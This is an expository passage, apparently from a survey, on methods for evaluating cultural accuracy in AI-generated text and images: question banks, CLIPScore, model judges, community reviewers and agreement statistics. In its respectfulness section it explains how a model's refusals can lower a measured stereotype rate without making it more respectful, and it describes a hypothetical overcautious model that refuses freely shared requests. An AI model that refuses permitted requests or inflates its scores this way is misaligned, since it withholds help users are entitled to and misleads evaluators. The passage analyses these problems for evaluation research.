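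A defender of community authority could reply that it need not give leaders a veto. Outsiders can also misrepresent *chhaupadi*, for example by using it to portray Nepal as backward without mentioning that Nepalis led the campaign to end it. This is a good reason to consult community members, including the critics, but it doesn't justify letting anyone forbid the lesson.

The case for openness is weakest for a restricted ceremony that a researcher photographed without consent a century ago. Suppose the photograph is now online, and a teacher wants an image generator to produce something similar for a worksheet. Ten-year-olds can learn, without seeing the ceremony, that it exists and why its members keep it private. Leaving the picture out of the worksheet does not prevent criticism or scholarship, and a historian who needs the original photograph to study how the researcher worked can still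 find it online.

The two cases suggest that communities have a strong claim to withhold particular content and a much weaker one to control what others conclude about them. The two claims can still conflict. Xhosa men in South Africa are not supposed to reveal what happens during their initiation into manhood, but young men have died after botched circumcisions during initiation. A health lesson has to warn pupils about the danger and tell them where to get help. It can do so without describing the songs or the teaching, though some initiated men would consider even the warning a breach of secrecy.

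## Automatic tests: question banks, similarity scores and model judges

Marking the 540 AI-written Indian stories took 108 residents, and several of the models had successors by the time the results appeared. Researchers who want a figure for every new model therefore use tests that run without people. A question bank tests what a model knows, and a similarity score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A model judge is an AI model that grades another model's story or picture.

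### Question banks

People usually still write the questions and answers. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD* by asking people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about everyday life, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Five people from each place gave up to three answers per question, and local reviewers merged answers that meant the same thing. In the short-answer version, a model scores a point if its answer matches any of the local answers. In the multiple-choice version, the right option is the most common local answer and the wrong ones come from other countries.

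The models tested in 2024 averaged 79 percent on short questions about the United States in English, but 12 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the question set to 33 pairs of language and place and invited teams to compete. On the new material, the best multiple-choice system, built on GPT-5-mini, averaged 95 percent. The best short-answer system, which combined GPT-5.2-chat with retrieval, averaged 59.5 percent, the same as GPT-4.1 without retrieval. The retrieval system's scores ranged from 82 percent for Singapore in English to 32 percent for Morocco in Arabic.

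Some short-answer scores are low because the marking program accepts only answers that match a listed one after it has removed accents and word endings. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 percentage points. Ousidhoum and colleagues kept exact matching because a looser program might accept "cake" for "croissant". Other scores are probably too high. Some systems got every question about China right in the older part of the set, and the organisers suspect that newer models had trained on the answers, which have been public since 2024.

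Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench* by asking contributors from 45 countries and regions for customs they knew from their own lives, such as reserving a seat in Singapore with a packet of tissues. An AI tool turned each custom into a question, which the contributor could revise to make it harder for a model. Five annotators per region then answered the questions, and the researchers kept the 1,696 on which at least four agreed.

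Each question in the easy version of CulturalBench has four options. In the hard version, the model gets the options one at a time, has to mark each true or false, and earns a point only if all four answers are right. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, scored 89.6 percent on the easy version and 61.4 percent on the hard one. People scored 92.4 percent on both.

Much of o1's drop is arithmetic. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *q*, and the four judgements are independent, its hard score is *q*⁴. A score of 0.614 then gives

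*q* = 0.614^(1/4) ≈ 0.89.

A model that always answered "false" would get three of the four options right on most questions, so that result is less impressive than it sounds.

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set of 21,853 multiple-choice questions about India, covering all its states and territories. Forty people wrote the questions using Wikipedia, a travel site, a newspaper and similar sources. GPT-4o averaged 87 percent, with 96 percent on general knowledge and 80 percent on naming the state a custom belongs to. The models tested struggled with questions about north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura, and about costume, cuisine and art.

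The CulturalBench and SANSKRITI results come from older models, and current ones would probably score higher. On *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture in images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0.

### High scores and poor lessons

The models that wrote the Indian stories could correctly answer most questions about what they had got wrong, so a model that scores well on a question bank may still write an inaccurate lesson. Question banks also have other weaknesses, and these matter more for heritage than for everyday facts.

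BLEnD leaves out questions that apply to only one country, so it can't cover the Marzanna doll or the order of a Meitei wedding. Its wrong options come from other countries, and it is easier to tell a Moroccan habit from a Swedish one than from a habit from a nearby community. The low scores on Chinese regional cuisines in Zeng and colleagues' test suggest that local options can be much harder.

Many questions also test the markers by which outsiders recognize a place. SANSKRITI includes questions on which Indian state people associate with a given dance or dress. A model scores a point for linking *kathakali* dance-drama to Kerala, and its score would not drop if it put *kathakali* in every story set there. Such associations can also raise a score without any knowledge of the custom. Chiu and colleagues found that a simple program that picked the option closest in meaning to the country's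 name, without using the question, scored 40 percent on the easy version of CulturalBench, where guessing would score 25 percent.

A multiple-choice test with a single right answer can also reward flattening. In BLEnD, an average of 3.16 of the five local people gave the most popular answer, so nearly two in five did not. A model that always picks the majority answer gets full marks, but a lesson that presented only that answer would misdescribe many families.

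CulturalBench can detect some flattening, because 142 of its questions have several right answers. One is about which utensils Chinese people usually use, and both chopsticks and spoons can be correct. On the hard version, the models averaged 50 percent on questions with one right answer and 21 percent on those with several. For people, the gap was only 6 points. A publisher worried about flattening would learn more from the scores on those 142 questions than from the overall score.

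### How a similarity score works

For pictures, the best-known image-text alignment score is CLIPScore. It uses CLIP, a model that converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, which researchers treat as arrows in space. The developers trained CLIP on captioned pictures from the web, adjusting it until each picture's arrow pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's arrow and away from those of other captions. The score is

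CLIPScore = *w* × max(cos(image, text), 0), with *w* = 2.5.

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real arrows have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the prompt is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3, and a picture is (6, −2, 3), which has length 7:

cos = (1×6 + 2×(−2) + 2×3) ÷ (3 × 7) = 8/21 ≈ 0.38

CLIPScore = 2.5 × 0.38 ≈ 0.95

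A second picture, with the vector (−3, 6, −2), has a cosine of 5/21 and a CLIPScore of about 0.60, so the program ranks it lower. The calculation does not refer to any tradition or to anyone who practises it.

*CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the score, uses the 2.5 to spread results more evenly between 0 and 1, so this number has no cultural meaning either. The paper also sets negative values to zero as a precaution, although it reports never observing any. The formula allows scores up to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out, so 0.95 doesn't mean 95 percent correct.

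### Culture in Action

Indonesian children play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the hand signs stand for an elephant, an ant and a man. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) reports that CLIPScore gave the higher score to a wrong picture of this game, which showed actual elephants.

They tested scores of this kind on social activities, because a greeting or a dance depends on what people do together as well as on objects. They used GPT-4o to extract 576 activities from the Cultural Atlas website and Wikipedia, in nine categories: dances, games, religious practices, greetings, celebrations, eating, concerts, weddings and funerals. The activities came from 16 countries, five in what they call the Global North (the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France) and eleven in the Global South (Iran, Turkey, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Nepal, Nigeria,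 South Africa, Brazil and Mexico). Six image models produced more than 19,000 pictures.

For each activity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed what a picture should show in its background, clothes, objects, interactions and layout. GPT-4o then removed duplicates and mistakes. Another model, InternVL3, listed what each generated picture showed, and a program compared the two lists to calculate the following measures.

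- Coverage is the share of expected features that appear in the pictures. Malakouti and colleagues call this "alignment", but it is different from an image-text alignment score.
- Hallucination is the share of features in the pictures that match nothing on the expected list.
- Exaggeration is how much more strongly a stereotype, such as the Eiffel Tower for France, shows up in a generated picture than in real photographs of the activity.
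- Faithfulness is the average of coverage, 1 − hallucination and 1 − exaggeration.

Two other measures show how much a model's pictures vary when it draws the same activity ten times. The table gives the main results, with the Global North first and the Global South second.

| Model | Coverage | Hallucination | Exaggeration | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
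| GPT-Image-1 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.57 / 0.52 |

Every model did worse on the Global South, although all did well on China. The models scored highest on concerts and eating, and celebrations were among their weakest categories.

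To check the measures, Malakouti and colleagues had pairs of people from 11 countries rate sample pictures from 1 to 5 for how well each showed the activity in the raters' country. The next table gives the rank correlation between different automatic scores and those ratings.

| Score | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| CLIPScore | −0.01 (South), 0.04 (North) |
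| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3 as a judge | 0.20 |
| Coverage alone | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness measure | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.48 |
| Another person | 0.58 |

CLIPScore was useless for this purpose, whereas in the ten-country study of cultural expectations it was only weaker than the alternatives. The faithfulness measure did about as well as GPT-4o, although it used a much weaker model to process the pictures.

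Malakouti and colleagues also report that image-text alignment scores rise with exaggeration, while people's ratings of faithfulness fall. The correlation between people's ratings of faithfulness and exaggeration was −0.67. Elsewhere they make only the weaker claim that alignment scores don't fall as exaggeration increases. Even if only that is true, a publisher who used CLIPScore to choose the best of ten pictures would have no protection against clichés.

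The researchers' own measure has a related weakness. They set the baseline for exaggeration with real photographs from Google, using CLIPScore to keep the best five of every 20. If CLIPScore favours clichés, these photographs are probably more clichéd than ordinary life, which makes the generated pictures look less exaggerated than they are. Exaggeration also has little effect on the combined measure, faithfulness. The exaggeration values in the table range from 0.04 to 0.12, and that difference changes faithfulness by less than 0.03, so Gemini could share first place even though its pictures were among the most exaggerated.

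AI models generated the lists of expected features, so the lists could have the same gaps as the models. People from seven of the countries marked 90 percent of the features as correct, and only 26 of 378 annotators reported that something was missing. These results are reassuring for national customs, but a person from Jakarta may not notice what a list omits about a village in Sulawesi.

### Why captions favour clichés

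CLIP's training helps explain this preference. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CultureCLIP* that the model learned mostly from short captions and takes in little beyond the first 20 tokens or so. During training, it had to tell the right caption from others picked at random, which rarely described anything similar, so it could succeed by recognising the general type of thing in the picture. In their example, CLIP often confuses two elderly Chinese deities, Yuelao and Taishang Laojun, because it gives too little weight to Yuelao's red thread and Taishang Laojun's alchemical furnace.

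The same process would also shape what CLIP associates with a country's name, though this is an inference. People who post a photograph of a temple or a batik shirt are likely to put "Indonesia" in the caption. Someone who posts a picture of children in T-shirts playing a hand game in Jakarta will more likely write their names. CLIP would then learn to associate "Indonesia" with temples and batik, so adding either to a picture would raise its similarity score with any prompt that names the country, even though an annotator who lives there would see the temple as a cliché.

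### Model judges

A model judge can take more into account than a similarity score because it works from written instructions. The researcher gives it the original request, the finished text or picture, and a grading prompt, for example an instruction to mark cultural accuracy from 1 to 5 and quote every passage that a local reader would find wrong. Researchers check the judge's marks by comparing them with marks that people give to some of the same material.

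The most detailed comparison for text is *JuICE* (2026). Researchers had three models write 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the errors in each text. The final set contains only the 7,470 errors of culture, language or logic that every person who checked them agreed on.

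Some errors were simple, while others depended on what a detail suggests to a local reader. One story put a character from Bangladesh in a coffee shop, although readers there would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used jasmine, which Indonesians associate with funerals and ceremonies, as a pleasant city smell.

The researchers then asked ten newer or smaller models to find the errors. Precision is the share of a judge's marks that matched a real error, and recall is the share of real errors it found. F1 combines them:

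F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 55% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 34% | 0.43 |

Even the best judge missed nearly half of the errors, and more than half of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Some of these false alarms may have been real errors on which the two native speakers disagreed, so the precision figures could be too low. The recall figures are probably too high, because AI models had originally found many of the errors. For errors that people had found, no judge's recall exceeded 48 percent.

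The model judges had the most trouble detecting missing context. The six best found 38 to 69 percent of plain cultural inaccuracies, but only 19 to 31 percent of the places where a text left out something essential. When Gemma 4 was given definitions and examples of the different kinds of error, its recall rose from 34 to 39 percent, but its precision fell from 60 to 52 percent.

Model judges do much better when they have a written norm to check against. Arif and colleagues had two judges check whether advice matched a documented local norm. On 20 answers that three people had also labelled, each judge agreed with the majority 90 percent of the time, and the judges were usually stricter when they disagreed with the annotators. Comparing advice with a given norm is much easier than finding unknown errors in a long text, so the difference from the *JuICE* results isn't an exact measure of how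 much the written norm helps.

In other studies, agreement between model judges and people varies widely by community and by question. Vo and Koyejo's *CURE* (2025), a test of written answers unrelated to the image study *CuRe*, reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its judge and three trained annotators. About a fifth of the 400 answers still produced serious disagreement, most often over distinctions between subgroups, which is where flattening occurs. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the ratings that five judges, including GPT-5.5, gave illustrated stories matched those of Hausa representatives fairly well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.80. For AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The AmaXhosa representatives agreed with one another moderately well, so disagreement among them probably does not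 fully explain this result.

Model judges can also give marks that are far too high. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared the marks given by Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator to 1,238 answers. On one of four criteria, the human's average mark was 0.05 and the model's was 0.57. On another, the two agreed closely. *DIWALI* (2025) found that two small models used as judges gave texts adapted for Indian readers higher marks for cultural relevance than five people did.

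### When the judge shares the writer's gaps

Suppose models A and B each write a story with ten mistakes. The judge misses six of A's mistakes because it lacks the same information as A, but it misses only one of B's. It would then report four mistakes for A and nine for B, and a publisher would choose A even though the stories are equally wrong. The risk of a skewed comparison is greatest when the same model writes and judges a story, but models from different companies may also share gaps, since much of their training text comes from the web.

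Huang and colleagues' image set gives some evidence of this. The model Qwen2.5-VL helped select the cultural concepts, wrote the captions and graded the pictures that another model drew from them. Its scores for cultural fidelity averaged 4.1 out of 5 for art and 4.0 for architecture, while three experts' scores averaged 2.9 for both. The experts rated only pictures that Qwen had already passed, which by itself would make Qwen's scores look generous. But this can't fully explain the gap, because Qwen's and the experts' averages for daily life were almost equal, at 4.2 and 4.1.

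The circularity is only partial, because a model that can correctly answer a direct question about its own mistake may also detect that mistake when grading. This is a reason to ask a model judge specific questions ("Who wears *mundavalya* at a Marathi wedding?") instead of asking for an overall mark. Someone who knows the tradition has to write those questions.

### Respect, politeness and refusal

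In most automatic tests of respectfulness, researchers write loaded questions to draw out insulting or stereotyped answers, then count how often the model gives them. In the doctoral thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) used a global and a local set of such questions covering 12 cultures. A model judge decided which answers were harmful.

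Refusing to answer can improve the result of such a test without making the model any more respectful. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gives a stereotyped answer to a share *s* of the rest, its overall rate is

*s* × (1 − *r*).

If two models each stereotype people in half of their answers (*s* = 0.5), the rate is 50 percent for a model that never refuses and 28 percent for one that refuses 44 percent of the time, as Nano Banana 2 does for requests about race.

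Banerjee therefore added a test for excessive caution and scored answers for empathy, cultural sensitivity and culturally aware helpfulness. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also treats refusal as a separate criterion. Agreement among its model judges was especially weak on cultural sensitivity, and their interpretations varied with the language.

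Simple percentages can hide this disagreement. Imagine that a person finds 95 of 100 answers respectful and a judge passes all 100. They agree on 95 percent of the answers, but the judge has not detected a single problem. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is also 0.95, because a judge that passes everything always matches the person's 95 favourable marks. Kappa is therefore 0, which means the judge agrees with the person no more often than expected by chance.

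*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its automatic score for cultural sensitivity against the judgments of one native speaker per country, using 50 scenarios for each. The speakers had lived in their countries for at least 15 years, but one person's judgments can't show how much people in a country disagree about what is respectful.

*InsideOut* (2025) comes closer to separating respect from politeness by using a model to judge whether a generated interview script treats a culture from the inside or as something foreign. This test could detect a courteous script that treats a wedding as an exotic spectacle. OpenAI's o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.53 with two human experts, who reached about 0.60 with each other, while Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.16, worse than chance. But a generated script can also use an insider's "we" without any right to it, which may offend people from that culture.

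Respect for secrecy and consent needs a different kind of test, because a model judge that hasn't been given the seasonal rule for Coyote stories has no basis for marking down a polite retelling in May, out of season. One possible test would pair each request for restricted knowledge with a similar request for something the community shares freely. A model that follows the community's rules would decline the first, explain why, and answer the second. A model that is only polite would answer both, and an overcautious one would refuse both. The community would have to write the answer key, and it might not want even the questions about some ceremonies to be public.

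The table below covers the main methods. "Expected-feature list" means the approach in *Culture in Action*.

| Method | Error | Cliché | Flattening | Omission | Disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank | Yes, for the facts it asks about | No, and it can reward one | Partly, if it has several right answers or local wrong options | No, because it doesn't examine the lesson | No |
| CLIPScore | Only obvious mismatches with the prompt | No, and it may reward one | No | Only obvious gaps, such as a missing main object | No |
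| Expected-feature list | Partly | Partly | Partly, if the list includes local variants | Yes, for features on the list | No |
| Model judge alone | About half, with the best judges | Some | Some | Less than a third | Unreliably |
| Model judge with a checked answer | Yes, for the point in question | If the answer describes it | If the answer names the local practice | If the answer says what must appear | If the answer states the community's rule |
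| Loaded questions | No | Partly, for stereotypes of people | No | No | Open insults, but not breaches of secrecy or consent |

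## Review by people who belong to the culture

Most automatic tests still depend on someone who knows the tradition to write the questions or check the answers. In a community review, such people judge the generated text or pictures directly. A museum might show three makers a draft display panel, while a research team might ask a hundred residents to assess stories. Either way, the organiser has to decide who reviews the material, what they look at, how they record faults and how to handle disagreements.

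### Choosing the reviewers

Nationality is a weak qualification for reviewing pictures of a tradition. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 37 people from Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India about generated pictures of their own cultures. Three participants in the Pakistani workshop would all count as Pakistani annotators for a picture of the spring festival Nauroz, but their knowledge of it differed. One said that people in Skardu, in the northern mountains, celebrate it for ten days and hold contests with eggs. Another knew it as a day of music and sport, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

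One solution is to choose reviewers from a particular place, as Bhagat and colleagues did with the 108 residents who marked the Indian stories. Another is to choose people who use the objects pictured. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers recruited ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects it knew well, such as a guide cane or the long snake boat raced in Kerala. The blind participants found faults by imagining how they would hold a cane or read the braille with their fingers.

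A community can also appoint one person to review for it. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, each had a lead who rated the AI-generated images on behalf of all members. The lead had first worked with members to choose 400 photographs that showed how they wanted to be seen. This gives the lead a mandate that a volunteer from a mailing list lacks, but members who disagreed with the choice of photographs cannot submit their own ratings.

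None of these reviewers can speak for everyone in their culture, and recruiting a panel doesn't settle who has authority over a tradition. The organiser can avoid overstating the result by reporting that "two stitchers from one village, both over 60, rejected this pattern" rather than that "the community rejected this pattern", which hides who was asked. Other people in the village can then dispute the claim. For a school lesson, a practitioner and a second person of a different age or from a different district would catch more errors than two similar people.

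### Prompts, marks and reasons

If a publisher already has a draft lesson, the reviewers can read it. Researchers who want to test a model need prompts, which either they or the reviewers can write. Qadri and colleagues had participants combine an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. An outsider probably wouldn't have thought of many of these prompts. But one person's prompts may be harder than another's, so this approach can't show which country a model depicts worst. A fixed template allows that comparison but covers less of what people care about.

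Reviewers can then mark individual faults, answer a checklist or give the whole item one rating. Highlighting a passage shows an editor where to look. The Kerala and Tamil Nadu groups' comments became checklists of five to ten yes-or-no points for each object, and a picture passed only if it met every point. Of 50 generated pictures of each object, 40 percent of the guide canes passed and none of the snake boats did. The disability organisations' leads preferred a single rating from 1 to 5, because they found it hard to separate poor representation from poor image quality. A single rating is enough to reject a picture, but an illustrator needs to know what was wrong to repair it.

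The written explanation is often the most useful part of a review, but some reviewers can't supply one. Several of the South Asian participants could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe". Requiring a reason for every mark would lose these reactions, so reviewers should be able to write "something is off here" on the form and leave the explanation to a later conversation. One Sri Lankan participant said that five people looking at the same image would each point out something different, and that all of them would look more closely the next time.

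### Writing down expectations before seeing the picture

The researchers behind *Back to the Communities* originally planned a benchmark. They compiled a list of cultural elements from 27 earlier studies and took it to 34 people in three online workshops in March and April 2025. Participants added many items, including gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. They also warned against a universal test, and one said, "I think it's better to go back to the communities". The team gave up the benchmark and designed a review with six steps:

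1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about who they are, including their culture and age.
2. The organisers fix the prompts, so that every group uses the same ones.
3. Before seeing any picture, the evaluator writes down what it should and should not contain.
4. Someone generates at least three pictures from each prompt.
5. The evaluator rates each picture and notes which expectations it met.
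6. The group discusses the results.

The researchers tried this kind of review with groups from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each group included a member of the research team, and 16 outside evaluators aged 21 to 57 took part, 13 of them women. Including the workshops, the project involved 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers used only Google's Gemini app to generate images, making three pictures per prompt from 13 prompts for each of the eight countries, or 312 in total. The subjects included a family, a breakfast, a birthday party, traditional medicine and a young person greeting an old one.

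The first two rating questions were whether the picture responds to the prompt and whether it reflects real life, each answered on a five-point scale from "yes" to "no". They need to be separate because a picture can respond to the prompt without reflecting real life. One Mexican evaluator said of the clothes in a picture that people "simply don't wear" them in real life, though the picture was clearly meant to be Mexican. Evaluators also judged whether the elements made sense together, named any stereotypes or demeaning connotations, and recorded how satisfied they were and how the picture made them feel.

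Writing expectations first should help most with omissions, which highlighting misses. One evaluator expected a Nigerian picture to include Akwete, a cloth associated with the Igbo people, and so could record that it was missing. Evaluators also commit to a view before an attractive picture can influence them. No group skipped this step, so the study can't show how much it changed the ratings. Writing expectations first can also make evaluators too strict. A Nigerian evaluator complained that none of the breakfasts was typically Igbo, but if the prompt specified only a Nigerian breakfast, a Yoruba or Hausa one would have been just as good.

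On average, the evaluators found that the pictures only "somewhat" matched the prompt, reflected real life and made sense. They saw stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of them, and demeaning connotations in about half of those. The share with stereotypes is far higher than in the ten-country study by Nayak and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the models, but these evaluators also saw 39 pictures of their own country, enough to notice a recurring costume. The wording of some prompts, such as a "typical" family or school, also encouraged stereotypes.

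The ratings varied greatly by subject and country. Pictures of birthday parties were rated worst. The Irish ones had leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, as if for St Patrick's Day. The Ugandan group found 60 percent of its pictures demeaning, partly because they showed rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Nigerian group found only 3 percent demeaning.

The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture but nothing demeaning in any of them. Its members explained that the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. Insiders can share a cliché, or at least not mind it, so a panel may approve a flattering picture for a lesson in which it is misleading. Asking separately about stereotypes and demeaning content helps, because the Swiss evaluators still recorded the stereotypes that didn't offend them. Outsiders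 are not a better alternative. A Pakistani participant in the South Asian workshops admitted that he would judge pictures of Africa by his own biased view of it.

The trial has several weaknesses. The team members rated their own cultures and recruited people through convenience sampling, all the prompts were in English, and each culture was defined as a country. Gemini sometimes produced suspiciously similar pictures from similar prompts, and a downloaded picture could differ from the one on the screen. None of the 312 pictures was a real photograph. A workshop participant who found generated images unsettling wondered if she felt this way only because she knew how they had been made. Mixing in some unlabelled photographs would have helped answer her question.

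### Hawaiʻi teachers as auditors

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know what teachers would need in order to check AI output themselves. In March 2025 they met 22 public school educators in four one-hour sessions of four to seven people. They held the sessions at two elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a programme taught in Hawaiian. All but one participant had used AI, and 15 had used it for teaching.

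The facilitators showed them three kinds of output: the pineapple puzzle, a conversation between a pupil and a simulated Captain James Cook (the British navigator who reached Hawaiʻi in 1778), and a set of pictures, including a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" and the *ʻohe kāpala* stamp.

The simulated Cook presented his exploits in Hawaiʻi as feats of navigation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about Cook directly, it also gave a mild account, mentioning growing tensions and his "tragic" death but not his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief or the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. The real Cook may have been boastful too, but the format, which some educational AI products offer, is a problem because nobody else is in the conversation to contradict him.

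The researchers grouped what the teachers said about cultural misrepresentation into five concerns.

| Concern | One of the teachers' examples |
|---|---|
| Incorrect information | Hawaiian text with phrases no one would use in a letter, or without the *ʻokina*, the mark for a catch in the throat |
| Superficial culture | Knowledge of famous songs such as "Aloha ʻOe" but little beyond them |
| Western narratives | History in which the American government "came in to save the day" |
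| Too little diversity | Classrooms with only Polynesian children, although one teacher put the share of white pupils at her school at about 30 percent |
| Culture as history | A "modern" classroom that looked like the 1980s, and *hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing, as an old-fashioned line drawing |

The teachers then sketched tools that would help them find such problems. The most distinctive idea was to trace a source's genealogy. A teacher who doubted an answer could open the linked source and see who wrote it, who taught the writer, and who taught that teacher. An ordinary citation lets a reader check that a document contains a statement. But every reading of a proverb will match some document, and the lineage shows whose reading it is.

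This would be difficult to build. A language model's answer usually can't be traced to one document, so a program might find a related source without being able to show that the answer came from it. People would also have to compile the lineages. An elder who learned a story from her grandmother may not appear in any catalogue, so she could look less trustworthy than a published author with a list of well-known teachers. Some participants were already reluctant to put their own Hawaiian teaching materials online because they feared that hostile readers would misuse them.

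Other sketches showed which perspectives an answer included and which were missing. A program can check for a viewpoint the user names, but it can't list every viewpoint an answer might have left out. Zhao and colleagues also warn that presenting a false Western account as one perspective among several could make a historical injustice look like a matter of opinion. A third group of designs flagged problems with a bright warning. Pupils could add their own flags and choose the type of bias, which would make checking part of the lesson.

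### The case for auditing as a community task

Research on audits by ordinary users has mostly treated them as individuals who notice and report faults separately. Zhao and colleagues argue that this doesn't work well for culture, because the relevant knowledge is unevenly distributed even within one school, as in the teachers' split over the pineapple puzzle. A teacher who has just arrived from the mainland and checks a worksheet alone may approve it in good faith. The same teacher could catch the fault if they had a record of colleagues' earlier objections.

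They also argue that the community should benefit from the work. Most audits aim to improve a model, so volunteers send their findings to a company that may do nothing with them. The teachers rarely talked about influencing the companies. They wanted to know whether a particular lesson was fit for their class, or whether to use AI for it at all. A shared record would help them decide, even if no developer read it.

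The proposed tool is a browser extension connected to a database of reports that the community keeps on its own computers. Newcomers could search old reports and flag doubtful output, and more experienced members would review the flags. People would gain responsibility as others came to trust their judgement. People who disagreed would each record their reasons.

The argument about who can spot the faults is convincing, but the tool exists only as a design, and no one has measured whether it would catch more of them. Participants also disagreed about who should run it. One session favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred each school to run its own. The 22 participants were volunteers from elementary schools on one island, and none took part as pupils or cultural practitioners, so other people in Hawaiʻi might want something different.

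### Agreement when errors are rare

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 passages from generated lessons and mark the ones that contain an error. The table shows two invented results, one for a poor set of lessons and one for a good set.

| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers mark the passage | 45 | 1 |
| Only the first marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second marks it | 5 | 5 |
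| Neither marks it | 45 | 89 |

Raw agreement is the share of passages on which they made the same decision. It is (45 + 45)/100 = 90 percent for the poor set and (1 + 89)/100 = 90 percent for the good one. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is what the two would reach by marking the same number of passages at random. In the poor set, each reviewer marks 50 of the 100:

chance agreement = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50

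*κ* = (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

In the good set, each marks 6:

chance agreement = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872

*κ* = (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11

The low kappa reflects a real problem, since the reviewers marked 11 passages in the good set between them but both marked only one of these. The 90 percent agreement comes almost entirely from passages that neither had any reason to mark. But kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. If one more of the second reviewer's marks had fallen on a passage the first had marked, kappa would have been 0.29.

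The same thing happens with real data. In the study of cultural objects, a researcher and GPT-4o applied the checklists to the generated pictures. They agreed on 84 percent of the guide canes and 83 percent of the snake boats, but kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is about 0.67 for the canes and 0 for the boats. The researcher passed no boats, while GPT-4o passed 17 percent of them, so the researcher had rejected every boat that GPT-4o approved.

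For groups of three or more, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha measures agreement among reviewers, and on a rating scale it can count "yes" against "mostly" as a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no". In *Back to the Communities*, average alpha across seven questions was highest for the Pakistani group (0.53) and the Irish group (0.42). It was close to zero, the level expected by chance, for the South Korean group (0.01) and slightly below that for the Nigerian group (−0.06).

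These averages also need careful interpretation. The Swiss group's average was 0.29, but it includes a perfect 1.00 for stereotypes and another for demeaning content. On those two questions, the Swiss evaluators gave the same answer for every picture, so the observed and expected disagreement were both zero. The ratio of the two is then undefined, so the 1.00 must be a convention of the software or the researchers. Without those two questions, the Swiss average falls to 0.01.

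### What an agreement score leaves out

A low agreement score (alpha) can mean either that a reviewer was careless or that they knew something the others didn't. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator gave low marks to a picture with Bavarian lederhosen, which the French-speaking evaluators had accepted. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, thought a picture that the two men liked was demeaning. The youngest South Korean evaluator objected to faces with double eyelids, which are part of a beauty standard she considered harmful, while two 57-year-olds did not. The Irish and Pakistani groups, which agreed most, each consisted of women in the same age range. A researcher could therefore get a high alpha by recruiting similar people.

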